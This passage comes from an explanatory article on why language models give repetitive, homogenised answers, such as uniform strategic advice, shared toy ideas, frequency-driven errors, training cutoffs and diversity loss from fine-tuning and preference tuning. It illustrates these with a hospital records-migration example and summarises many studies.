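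The gain in the variety of ideas was much less certain. Among replies in which the labelling model could identify an idea, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest wordings. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, and that rise could easily be due to chance. The share of replies with no identifiable idea rose from 20% to around 40%. Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure how good the new metaphors were.

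It may not matter much if a more unusual metaphor is also more obscure, but a list of risks has to be useful. If the manager told her model to avoid obvious answers, it might list an unlikely danger and leave out a common one. The experiment gives her a reason to try several wordings and combine the results, but not to drop the plain request.

The two teams also disagree about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues concluded from the min-p result that developers need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that there is no good evidence that min-p increases variety, so its failure reveals little about what users or product designers could achieve with other methods.

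### The same strategy for every company

Stale metaphors do little harm, but stale advice can be expensive. Angelo Romasanta, Llewellyn Thomas and Natalia Levina tested strategic advice and published the results in *Harvard Business Review* in March 2026. They gave seven leading models a choice between two options on each of seven familiar business questions. University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting* lists them:

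- explore new opportunities or exploit existing strengths
- centralise or decentralise
- favour the short term or the long term
- compete or collaborate
- make radical or incremental changes
- differentiate the product or sell a standard one cheaply
- automate jobs or use technology to assist the people who do them

The researchers varied the type of company, such as a start-up or a conglomerate, and whether the prompt asked an open question or told the model to work through the arguments for and against. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports that the models included GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and that there were 15,000 trials. Levina, in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, says only that there were thousands of trials.

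The researchers expected the models' choices to vary if they based their advice on each company's situation, but on most questions the choices hardly varied. Almost all the models recommended differentiation, and they nearly always preferred assisting workers to automating their jobs. They also favoured the long term, even when a company's survival might depend on short-term measures. Rewording the question or telling the models to weigh the pros and cons often didn't change their preferences. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen, detailed descriptions of the company weakened the preferences only modestly.

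The models differed noticeably on only one question, whether to explore or exploit. ChatGPT tended towards exploring, while others leaned more towards exploiting. A manager who used only one model would not have seen this difference. When the researchers let the models answer freely, they often recommended both options at once, such as a distinctive product that is also the cheapest. Strategy scholars consider such combinations risky because they leave a company without clear priorities.

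However, giving the same advice every time is not necessarily bad. Suppose that 70 out of 100 companies should favour the long term and 30 should favour the short term. A model that recommends the long term to all of them is right 70 times. A model that recommends the long term to a random 70% of companies and the short term to the rest gives more varied advice, but is right only 58 times on average (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). Only an adviser who can tell the two kinds of company apart would do better than the first model.

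The uniform preference is the same error for each of the 30 companies whose circumstances call for the other option. To measure this error, the researchers would need cases with an answer that experts agree on, such as a firm that will run out of cash in three weeks. The published results show that context had little effect on the models' recommendations, but they do not measure how often the recommendations were wrong or how much harm those errors would cause.

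The labels may also have contributed. The study calls the cheap, standard product "commodification", a word with negative associations. Business textbooks call a closely related approach "cost leadership", and the strategy scholar Michael Porter recommended it for some firms. If the prompts used "commodification", the models could have been reacting partly to the word rather than the strategy. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina suspect that the models absorbed such associations from their training text.

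The researchers compare a model to a newly qualified MBA or a junior consultant who repeats whatever is popular, which implies that a human adviser might make the same choices. Without answers from human consultants to the same questions, it is hard to know whether a company would do better by hiring one.

Rogelberg reports that the researchers still think models can help generate alternatives and find blind spots. They may be right, but their experiment did not test this. Each question already contained both options, so the models never had to generate a missing one.

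The hospital manager faces a similar choice between moving all the records in one weekend and moving one department at a time. Suppose she tells the model that the old supplier will switch off its system on Monday, and it recommends going department by department. She could ask again in a fresh chat without mentioning the deadline. If she gets the same recommendation with the same reasons, the deadline probably played no part in the first answer, and she should check whether the advice is feasible.

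### Nine people and one toy

An older experiment on inventing toys does include a human comparison. Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung randomly assigned adults to do creative tasks with ChatGPT, with a web search or without help. Raters judged the ideas from the ChatGPT groups more creative. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reran the analysis from the original data and code in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"* and got the same main results. The ChatGPT groups' advantage ranged from 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations across six experiments.

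Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch then reanalyzed Lee and Chung's data to see how much the ideas differed from one another. One task was to invent a toy from a brick and a fan. *New in Nature*, a summary from the authors' own Mack Institute, reports that 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users overlapped with other ideas in the group. Nine people, working separately, called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, gives the share of unique ideas as 6% with ChatGPT and 100% without it.

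The pattern extended beyond toys. Across five experiments, the ChatGPT groups' ideas were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 statistical comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two significant results, although the comparisons share data and so are not independent.

The experiment showed a benefit to each person but a loss to the group. Each of the nine inventors had what looked like a good idea, probably a better one than they would have had alone. But they could not have known from the screen that eight other people had the same idea.

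These results come from older models. Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that the researchers used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that GPT-4's ideas were more diverse than GPT-3.5's but still far less diverse than people's. More recent similarity figures from Schaeffer and colleagues give some reason to think that newer models still have the problem, but those figures measure something different and include no comparison with people.

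The size of the gap also depends on the task. A brick and a fan do not suggest any well-known toy, so people working alone come up with different ideas, but almost everyone associates time with a river. A list of risks for a hospital's records probably falls in between, because experienced managers have read similar guidance and would name many of the same dangers.

A longer list of options is not always better. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes a randomised trial with 305 MBA students. Students who used a language model produced more alternatives, but if they started using it while still defining the problem, their alternatives had less strategic focus. This did not happen when they used the model only to generate and evaluate options.

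The paper suggests that a model's early description of a problem anchors people, limiting where they look afterwards. The researchers arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. If it is right, the manager should write down what she thinks the problem is before she opens the chat. Otherwise the model may influence her list of risks as well as supplying its own.

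### Counting what is missing

None of these experiments measures whether a model misses the same risks every time. No complete list of metaphors or toys exists to check the replies against, and the strategy questions supplied both answers in advance. Fox and colleagues and Chen and colleagues could check the replies, but they asked models to detect gaps that the researchers had planted. The claim that a model repeatedly leaves the same risks off a list is therefore an inference from repetition in other tasks. It is plausible, but these experiments give no basis for attaching a percentage to it.

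How often a model repeats itself is also a poor measure of how much it leaves out, because much of the repetition in lists of risks is useful. If the broken laboratory link appears in all fifty lists, the model is working as it should. A model whose lists had nothing in common would be useless, even though it would score very well for diversity.

Embeddings would not help much in detecting omissions. Suppose two lists share nine risks, but only one list includes a tenth, records attached to the wrong patient. The lists would probably have almost identical embeddings, although the missing risk might be the one that kills someone. Two lists of the same ten risks could have less similar embeddings than those two if one was a table and the other was prose.

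To test this directly, researchers would first ask several specialists to agree on a list of risks before seeing any output from a model. The researchers would then describe the hospital to one model in many fresh chats and calculate the share of replies that mentioned each risk on the list. If a risk appeared in half the replies, its absence from the others would be a random omission, but a risk that never appeared might be a blind spot.

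It takes a surprising number of replies to be confident about the second kind. If a risk has probability p of appearing in each reply, all n replies miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with never having seen the risk:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With five replies, the limit p is 45%, so the model could mention a risk in almost half its replies even if that risk is missing from all five lists. The limit falls to 14% with 20 replies and about 6% with 50, the number that Jiang and colleagues collected for each request. The manager can see from her five lists that the answers vary, but she cannot conclude that the model never mentions a particular risk.

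The specialists' list would probably be incomplete, so they could also judge any risks in the replies that were not on it, without knowing whether a person or a model had suggested them. The researchers would also need lists from hospital managers working alone, since a risk that both the model and most managers overlook is a different problem from one that only the model overlooks.

The researchers could then test whether the lists reflect the particular hospital by adding that it had recently merged with another and still had duplicate patient numbers. If most of the lists now included mismatched records, the model would have omitted them earlier partly because it lacked this information. If the lists still left them out, the manager could not rely on better background information to fix the problem.

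Finally, because Chen and colleagues found a gap between judging and listing, the researchers could ask the model about each missing risk by name. If the model explained the risk well, it had learned about it in training, but a general question had not brought it out. If the explanation was wrong or empty, the omission more likely came from the model's training text.

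## How does training data produce errors that recur?

A model learns by predicting text, so its replies depend on what people have written, how often they wrote it and when. Errors can recur for four reasons. Common claims become the default answer, even when they are false. The model learns little about things that people seldom write down. It has no text about events after its training cutoff, the date when the developer's collection of text ends. And if another model wrote part of the training text, the new model also learns some of that model's habits and mistakes. Asking again, writing a longer prompt or searching the web helps with only some of these problems.

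### Common claims become the default

Suppose that most articles about moving data recommend a full backup so that you can return to the old system if something goes wrong. This works for an office that closes at weekends, but a hospital admits patients on Saturday, and by Sunday the new system holds prescriptions and test results that Friday's backup lacks. If the model repeats the usual advice, the hospital manager's plan will only appear to allow a return to the old system.

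*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes how training data could produce these errors. In its framework, a model is more inclined towards some answers because of how often associations appear in the training text. It can then give an answer based on a common association even when the decisive detail in the prompt favours a different one.

Suppose, using invented odds, that the usual advice is initially 40 times as likely as a warning about the weekend's records. The manager mentions that the hospital will stay open, which favours the warning by 10 to 1. The usual advice is still four times as likely, so it appears in 80% of replies, and the majority of five replies is wrong 94% of the time. If she also explains what the backup will lack, and her whole description favours the warning by 200 to 1, the warning becomes five times as likely as the usual advice. A longer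 prompt can therefore correct the error, provided she knows which detail matters. With the shorter prompt, taking the majority of more replies makes the error more likely.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) notes that models trained on contradictory text tend to prefer the correct answer. The frequency of each answer explains part of this. If half the documents are right and the other half are split evenly among ten different errors, a model that copies these frequencies gives the right answer 50% of the time and each error only 5%. A model is much more likely to give a particular false answer if everyone who is wrong repeats the same one, as with a popular misconception.

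The best-known test of such misconceptions is TruthfulQA, from 2022. Voting among a model's answers lowered accuracy on this test. One question is which company makes the best razor, objectively speaking. According to *DISCO* (2025), models often answer Gillette, probably because of its advertising slogans, although the correct reply is that there is no objective answer.

A high score on TruthfulQA is now hard to interpret, because a model might get one simply by preferring cautious answers. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) found that the benchmark's true answers are longer and more cautious than its false ones, and that a classifier could partly separate the two by style.

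*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 874 multiple-choice questions, changing the wrong options while keeping the right one. One version used random wrong options from a prepared pool, and another used the most famous ones, judged by Wikipedia page views. The famous options lowered the accuracy of Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 65.1% to 58.7%, of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4% and of o1-mini from 70.1% to 64.5%.

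The effect is moderate in these models, which date from 2024 and 2025. Some small models did no worse with famous wrong options, perhaps because a world-famous name unrelated to the question is easy to rule out. Abdallah and colleagues also report that 99.8% of the errors in one subset went to an option more famous than the right answer, but this is largely because they had chosen the wrong options to be more famous.

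Further training does not reliably solve the problem. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test in which models saw obviously true or false claims, such as "the Renaissance began in Japan", and then had to judge surprising truths and common misconceptions. Their ability to tell what is true from what merely sounds true rose and fell during pre-training instead of improving steadily.

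### When one account crowds out another

A model can also repeat a common claim and leave out a less common one that deserves a mention. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,094 questions on which published sources disagree. For example, some sources say Mother Teresa was born on 26 August 1910, and others say 27 August. The team tested 32 models without web access. The best, Kimi K3, gave both accounts on 52.4% of the questions, only one on 45.3%, and failed on the remaining 2.4%.

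Pan and colleagues also counted how many documents in a public collection of web text supported each account. When support for the more common account was one standard deviation higher, models were 14 percentage points more likely to give only one account. The same increase in support for the less common account made them 15 points more likely to give both. Writing more about the better-known account therefore seems to do little to make models mention the other one.

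Models leave out some accounts that are stored in their weights. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of complete answers rose by 14 percentage points when it reasoned before answering, although reasoning adds no new facts to the weights. The smallest models in one family did slightly worse with reasoning, and in some cases a model treated one account as the consensus and dropped the other.

For 18.8% of the questions, none of the 32 models gave a complete answer. A web search could find the missing account, since every account in the test has public sources, but the manager would have to know there was a second account or read past the first few results.

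### What people seldom write down

Some facts are rare in text because few people know them, and others because the people who know them find them too obvious, embarrassing or local to write down. Researchers call the second cause reporting bias. For example, the phrase "people murder" is more common in text than "people breathe" (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026, *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*).

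A model could easily learn less about mismatched patient records than their danger justifies, because much of the evidence may never be published. A nurse who notices another patient's allergies on her screen will probably correct the record without reporting the error. If she does report it, the report may never leave the hospital. Suppliers have good reason to publish their successes, but a hospital that abandons a records transfer halfway has little reason to publish what happened. Perhaps only one clerk knows that two local clinics have given different patients the same number.

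Kamath and colleagues studied the same problem in models that process images and text. Someone who posts a photo is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the people in it. They estimated that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a collection of some two billion captioned images, described where things were in relation to each other, and another 0.1% mentioned that something was absent. Models trained on such captions did badly on questions that needed this information. Making the models and the collection larger helped somewhat with counting questions but hardly at all with the others. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help either.

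People supplied the missing information much more often when asked for it directly. When Kamath and colleagues asked paid participants simply to write captions, 2 out of 100 captions mentioned something absent. When the instructions specifically asked for this, 52 did. A hospital could similarly ask staff what nearly went wrong during the last change of system, because they probably wouldn't mention it if asked only for general comments.

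Small languages have a similar problem. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) argues that dialects and cultural references missing from training text can disappear from a model's output. United Nations University says that most large models learn mainly from North American and European material, and may give foreign or outdated accounts of conditions in Africa and Latin America. These are arguments rather than measurements, but if they are right, a hospital in Iceland should worry that a model may miss national rules on patient records that exist only in Icelandic.

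### How accuracy falls with rarity

A model trained on perfectly accurate text still makes errors about rare facts. A birthday, for example, follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) calculates that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 201 models on questions at seven levels of obscurity. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% overall but 67.4% at the sixth level, and the strongest models scored about 22% to 28% at the seventh, partly through lucky guesses. The decline is partly a result of the test's design, because Li assigned questions to levels by which of six reference models could answer them.

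Li also had GPT-5 write questions for the test. About 82% of them fell into the two easiest levels, whatever difficulty Li asked for. Li concludes that a model cannot reliably write questions about facts beyond its own knowledge. If the same is true of risks, asking a model for "obscure risks that most people miss" will mostly produce familiar ones.

A language model can recall more facts about well-documented subjects and still be wrong more often in what it says about them. *Beyond Questions* (2026) grouped subjects such as people and places by how many facts the database Wikidata holds about them. GPT-5.4 recalled 34% of the facts about the least documented group and 47% of those about the best documented, but the share of its statements that were correct was lower for the best documented group, at 62% compared with 69%. For DeepSeek V3.2, both recall and accuracy were higher for the best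 documented group. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracked facts through the training of a small model, also found better recall of frequent facts, but concluded that frequency alone does not determine what a model learns or forgets.

A question's wording can also affect whether a model answers correctly. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked about the same person under different names. Pythia-12B, a model with public training data, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In a preliminary test, changing the name this way switched the answer between right and wrong in 23.7% of pairs.

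The manager could therefore ask about "duplicate records", "merged charts" and "wrong-patient errors" separately, since one term may bring out information that another does not. Sampling more answers will also reveal a risk that the model produces only occasionally. A search engine can't find knowledge that nobody has published, so for that she needs the hospital's incident reports and a conversation with the clerk.

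### Events after the cutoff

Suppose the supplier replaced its transfer software in August, but the model's training text ends in June. Every new chat will describe the old software because all chats use the same weights. Asking again can't fix this, and five matching replies might even persuade the manager that the description is current.

She can fix it by pasting the supplier's release notes into the prompt or by using a product that searches the web. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that adding retrieved text to the prompt improved GPT-4's accuracy by 32.6% to 49.0% on FreshQA, a test of questions about changing facts. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the size of that gain may not apply to current products, but training text that ends in June can't contain information about what changed in an August release.

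The model still has to run the search. A general question about the risks of changing systems doesn't indicate that the software is new, so the model may answer from its weights alone. Even a change made shortly before the training cutoff could cause errors, because the training data may include years of text about the old version and only a few weeks of text about the new one. The manager should ask about the current version by name and check the date of the source.

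Later models can fill some gaps. Li describes asking successive models about a Chinese computer security contest. In May 2024, GPT-4o gave made-up names for the contest's challenges, and in February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones from 2023. The models came from different developers, so newer training text is only one possible reason for the improvement.

### Habits and mistakes from other models

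Developers often use one model to write training text for another. For example, models wrote fine-tuning examples for the reasoning version of Olmo 3. If those models tended to leave a paper procedure for weekend patients out of their checklists, Olmo 3 would have learned from many checklists with that omission.

Kamath and colleagues found omissions and errors in training text that GPT-4 had written for LLaVA-1.5, an image model. The developers had asked for the number and position of objects. Counting words appeared in 12.4% of the data, but the researchers estimated that only 6.0% contained real counting. Many of the other descriptions were wrong, such as "left of" for an object on the right. Only 0.6% of the data was about time, which the developers had not asked for.

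Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, traced one such habit to training documents. They gave each of five short story prompts, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times to each of four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and a small version of Olmo 3. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words, including "Elias", "Elara", "clockmaker" and "keeper", and more than half featured a lighthouse.

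The name Elias appeared about 900 times as often as in a collection of contemporary English novels, and it was rare in Olmo 3's pre-training text too. The researchers then searched the text from the later stages of Olmo 3's training and found 78,958 stories, of which 3,053, or less than 4%, contained at least one of the eleven words. The model was therefore not simply copying the most common kind of story.

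About three quarters of these training stories came from WildChat, the collection of chatbot conversations, or from datasets based on it, but the words were more common elsewhere. They appeared in 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those used for preference tuning and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that later training steered the model away from stories with adult content or copyrighted characters and left harmless ones, such as those about a lighthouse keeper. Typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer familiar wording and ideas, might also have contributed.

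Hamilton and Mimno identified the 3,053 stories by matching words, and the eleven words include "baker" and "mayor", which can appear in any story. They did not retrain the model without those stories to see whether the lighthouses disappeared. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) therefore overstates their work when it describes it as tracing the pattern all the way to its source documents.

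Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that such a habit is hard to remove with a prompt. When they gave 20 models a list of banned character names, the models mostly repeated new names instead. They got far better results when they had the model propose several sets of names and used a program to favour those that had appeared least often. This reduced the chance that two randomly chosen characters shared a name from 7.3% to 0.4%.

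Asking the manager's model to leave out staff training might likewise only produce its next most common risk. Recording the risks already found and asking for different ones could produce more variety, but a new risk, unlike a new character name, has to be real as well as different. A web search could supply a risk from an independent source, unless a model wrote the page it finds. *Losing our Tail, Again* warns that omissions could become permanent as developers keep training models on model-written text.

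### Who can check the training data?

Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders usually have to infer the cause of an error from a model's output. Pan and colleagues had to use a public collection of web text as a stand-in for the training data of the models they tested. They therefore found only an association between frequency and recall, and the real training data may contain quite different numbers of documents for each account.

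A model's output alone rarely reveals the cause of an error. If a commercial model never mentions mismatched patient records, its training text may have contained too little about them, or a later stage of training may have favoured shorter, more reassuring lists. For this reason, *Six misconceptions about large language models* objects to calling a model "the average of the internet". It argues that models do learn rare patterns, and that much of their blandness comes from developers' choices about tuning, temperature and standard prompts.

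An open model allows a better test. A developer could train two copies that differ only in whether the training text includes reports of mismatched records, then compare the risks they list. Hamilton and Mimno had Olmo 3's training documents but not this comparison. For the other three models in their study, outsiders cannot search the training text for the lighthouse stories.

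## How does preference tuning narrow what a model says?

Preference tuning takes the answers a model learned from its training text and makes the ones raters like more common and the others rarer. An option that used to appear in one reply in five may then appear in one in twenty, even though no rater thought it was wrong. Experiments on models saved at different stages of training confirm that the range of answers shrinks, but much of the loss comes before preference tuning, when the developer trains the model on example answers.

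### A reward and a penalty

In the standard method, the developer adjusts the weights to make this quantity as large as possible:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here y is a complete answer to the user's request, and r(y) is its reward, the score from the reward model. The starting model gives the answer with probability π₀(y) and the tuned model with probability π(y), so the sum is the tuned model's average reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model has moved from the starting model. It is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the tuned model's answers, and it is zero only if the two models give every answer with the same probability. The positive number β sets how much this divergence counts against the average reward.

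Without the penalty, the tuned model would do best by always giving the highest-scoring answer. With it, the best probabilities are

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes them add up to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a short proof. The idea is that at the best point, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. This requires r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) to be the same for every answer, and solving for π(y) gives the formula.

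Suppose that 30% of the base model's lists of risks include attaching records to the wrong patient. Raters find these lists alarming, so the reward model scores them 0.2 lower than the rest. If β is 0.1, the odds of such a list fall by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4, and only 5.5% of the tuned model's lists include the risk. If β is 0.02, the factor is exp(10), and about one list in 51,000 includes it.

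*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer that the starting model could give keeps some probability. The proof is correct, but that probability can be too small to help the hospital manager. At one in 51,000, she will in practice never see that list. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward itself pushes a model towards collapse, and that the penalty only opposes this push and needs careful adjustment.

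### When raters prefer the familiar

In that example, raters disliked the rarer lists. Preference tuning can also make a rare answer less likely when it is just as good as the common one. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the narrowing to raters' preference for typical text, or typicality bias, citing psychological research in which people found familiar, easily read text more truthful and better.

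To represent the bias, they split the reward into two parts:

r(y) = u(y) + α log π₀(y).

The first part, u(y), is how useful the answer really is. The second is larger for answers that the base model was already likely to give, and α is the strength of the raters' preference for such answers. Putting this reward into the earlier solution turns exp(α log π₀(y)/β) into π₀(y)^(α/β), so that

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β).

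If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power affects their relative probabilities. Any power above 1 favours the answers that were already common. This has the same effect as sampling at a lower temperature, except that it acts on whole answers instead of single tokens and is part of the model's weights.

For example, suppose the hospital could move its records all in one weekend, one department at a time, or with both systems running side by side for a month, and that all three ways would suit it equally well. The base model recommends them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α is twice β, the power is 3. The cubes of these probabilities are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum, 0.16, gives the tuned model's probabilities of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The chance that at least one of five replies recommends running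 both systems falls from 67% to 23%. The manager would need 59 replies instead of 14 to have a 95% chance of seeing that option.

### How strong is the preference for typical answers?

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request, where both answers had the same correctness rating. Then they fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the log-odds of preferring one answer to another equal the difference between their rewards. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from one base model (Llama 3.1 405B) and 0.65 using those from another (GLM 4.5), each with a standard error of 0.07. At these estimates, the odds that raters found an answer more helpful rose by 42% to 47% with each standard deviation of extra typicality.

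These values need converting before they go into the power 1 + α/β, because the regression used the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 200 tokens, the total is 200 times the average, so 0.57 is divided by 200 and becomes about 0.003. The table shows how much the conversion changes the result if β is 0.1.

| Value of α | Power | One weekend | By department | Side by side | Chance that five replies include "side by side" |
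|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no bias) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 67% |
| 0.003 (the estimate, adjusted for 200 tokens) | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 67% |
| 0.2 (the example above) | 3 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 23% |
| 0.57 (the estimate, unadjusted) | 6.7 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 1% |

The ratings are therefore good evidence that people favour typical answers, but they don't establish that this preference causes much of the collapse. Some of the preference may not be a bias, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more predictable.

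Zhang and colleagues also checked four other collections of preferences. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% if typicality made no difference. The ratings in one collection came from GPT-4 instead of people. Most of the collections had no separate correctness ratings, so the result may only reflect better answers being more probable.

### Name a tree

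For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) sent 96 short requests to 105 models, repeating each request eight times per model. One request was "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Parikh measured how concentrated the answers were by counting exact matches, which avoids the dispute between Jiang's and Schaeffer's teams over similarity scores. "Oak" made up 95% of the replies to the tree request. For 28 of the 96 requests, a single answer accounted for at least 80% of the replies.

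Models that avoided the most common answer often agreed on the next one. For example, 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup were mustard. When Parikh asked 44 of the models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian.

People's answers vary more than the models' do. For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models with American students who had listed examples of each category about twenty years earlier. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' replies, compared with 36% of the students' first responses. Only 31% of the students listed oak first. The tasks were not identical, since the students wrote down as many examples as they could. The students also came from one country and period, so a broader sample of people would probably give even more varied answers.

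The most common answer was the most frequent word in general use in only 14 of the 96 categories, so the models were not simply repeating common words. Training after the base model also makes a large difference. DeepSeek V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base, but V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, while V3.2 did so in only 7.

Although naming a tree is very different from advising a hospital, one-word answers make it clear how much of the concentration appears at each stage of training, because no one has to judge whether two long replies contain the same idea.

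### Which stage removes the most?

Researchers measure this narrowing by comparing the versions of a model that its developer saved after each training stage. Karouzos and colleagues did this for both fully tuned versions of Olmo 3, using 15 kinds of task. Parikh asked three series of open models each census question 20 times. The table gives variety as a percentage of the base model's. For Karouzos and colleagues, variety is the average distance in meaning between replies. For Parikh, it is the effective number of answers, calculated from the published entropy figures. This is the same measure used for the metaphors about time.

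| Model and researchers | After example answers | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, reasoning version (Karouzos and colleagues) | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 7B, direct version (Karouzos and colleagues) | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B (Parikh) | 28% | 24% | 23% |
| Olmo 3 7B (Parikh) | 44% | 34% | 33% |
| Tülu 3 8B (Parikh) | 50% | 49% | 53% |

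In every row, the largest drop comes from training on example answers, before the model has learned from a single preference. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked the much larger Tülu 3 70B for poems. Their measure of variety fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after the example answers and 10.8% after preference tuning. Typicality bias among raters may have contributed to the second drop, but it cannot have caused the first. (The people or models that write example answers may well favour typical text too, which would be a similar bias at an earlier stage.)

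The direct version of Olmo 3 lost less variety at first, possibly because its example answers came from more sources. The developer made it by training the reasoning version, which had learned from only two models, on further examples from several other models and sources. This restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. Preference tuning later removed much more variety from the direct version than from the reasoning version, and the two ended up almost equally narrow. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data influence when variety disappears, but may not change how much is left at the end. The two versions differ in more than the number of sources, so the comparison can't show that having more sources caused the smaller early loss.

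Some of the first drop may not be a real loss, because part of a base model's variety comes from failing to answer the question. Parikh therefore also examined the probabilities the models gave to about six leading answers in each category. The base models already ranked the most popular answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Example answers did not raise that share, but in the largest Olmo model they increased the popular answer's probability from 0.44 to 0.58. This suggests that the model had mostly learned which answers to favour from the training text, and that the example answers made it choose them more consistently.

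There are exceptions. When Parikh asked the same Olmo model to "pick a word", the base version never chose "serendipity" in 199 valid replies. After training on example answers, the model chose it more than any other word, at 14%. Preference tuning then reduced its share to 7%, and reinforcement learning to 2%. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also cite an analysis by Liu in which training on example answers preserved variety and preference tuning caused it to collapse. How much variety each stage removes evidently depends on the model and on how researchers measure it.

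### Describing the odds without following them

A tuned model can still contain information about answers that it rarely gives. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It chose A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it gave 70% and 30%.

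The error is the share of probability that would have to move to turn the model's distribution into the requested one. Across five such tasks, it averaged 0.52 for separate choices and 0.03 for descriptions. Asking the model to reason step by step before choosing reduced the error for separate choices only to 0.43. On some tasks, the model favoured its top choice so heavily that a 70–30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, but the highest available setting was 2.

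The instructions stated the odds, so the model had to do little more than repeat them in its description. An experiment with opinion surveys is more convincing because the model had to supply the odds itself. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from American surveys and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 different imaginary people. The combined answers had an error of 0.46 compared with the real respondents, while asking once for the percentages gave an error of 0.22. They also repeated the same question to the same imaginary person 50 times, and 57% of these pairs of person and question produced the same answer every time.

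Training after the base stage made the first kind of error worse in all three model families compared. In the Olmo 2 family, it rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after preference tuning and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Preference tuning added slightly more error than the example answers did. But the error also grew in a Mistral model whose published training included no learning from human preferences, so preference tuning is not the only cause.

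Jang and colleagues also mixed the weights of a base model (Qwen2.5) with those of its tuned version. The error rose from 0.20 to 0.46 as they added more of the change that tuning had made, and reached 0.52 when they exaggerated that change by a quarter. They kept the prompt the same throughout, so the result is good evidence that tuning caused the increase. More training on ordinary text and code did not have this effect.

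If the manager asks for one recommendation, she may get "one department at a time" in every chat, even if the model would estimate that this suits only 70% of hospitals like hers. Always giving the most likely recommendation is not a mistake in itself, but she cannot tell from five identical replies that the model would put the other options at 30%. She would have to ask for the alternatives and their probabilities.

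### Some models are too varied

A tuned model that varies less than its base model may still vary enough, because the base model may vary more than people do. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared four small tuned models directly with people. They calculated the chance that two independent answers to the same question match, which is Σ pᵢ² if answer i has probability pᵢ. The model's figure divided by the human one is 1 if their variety is equal, and 2 if the model has half as many effective choices as people.

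On questions from three large social surveys, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers were too uniform. On programming problems, the researchers measured how similar the programs' structures were and found ratios from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model wrote more varied programs than human programmers did.

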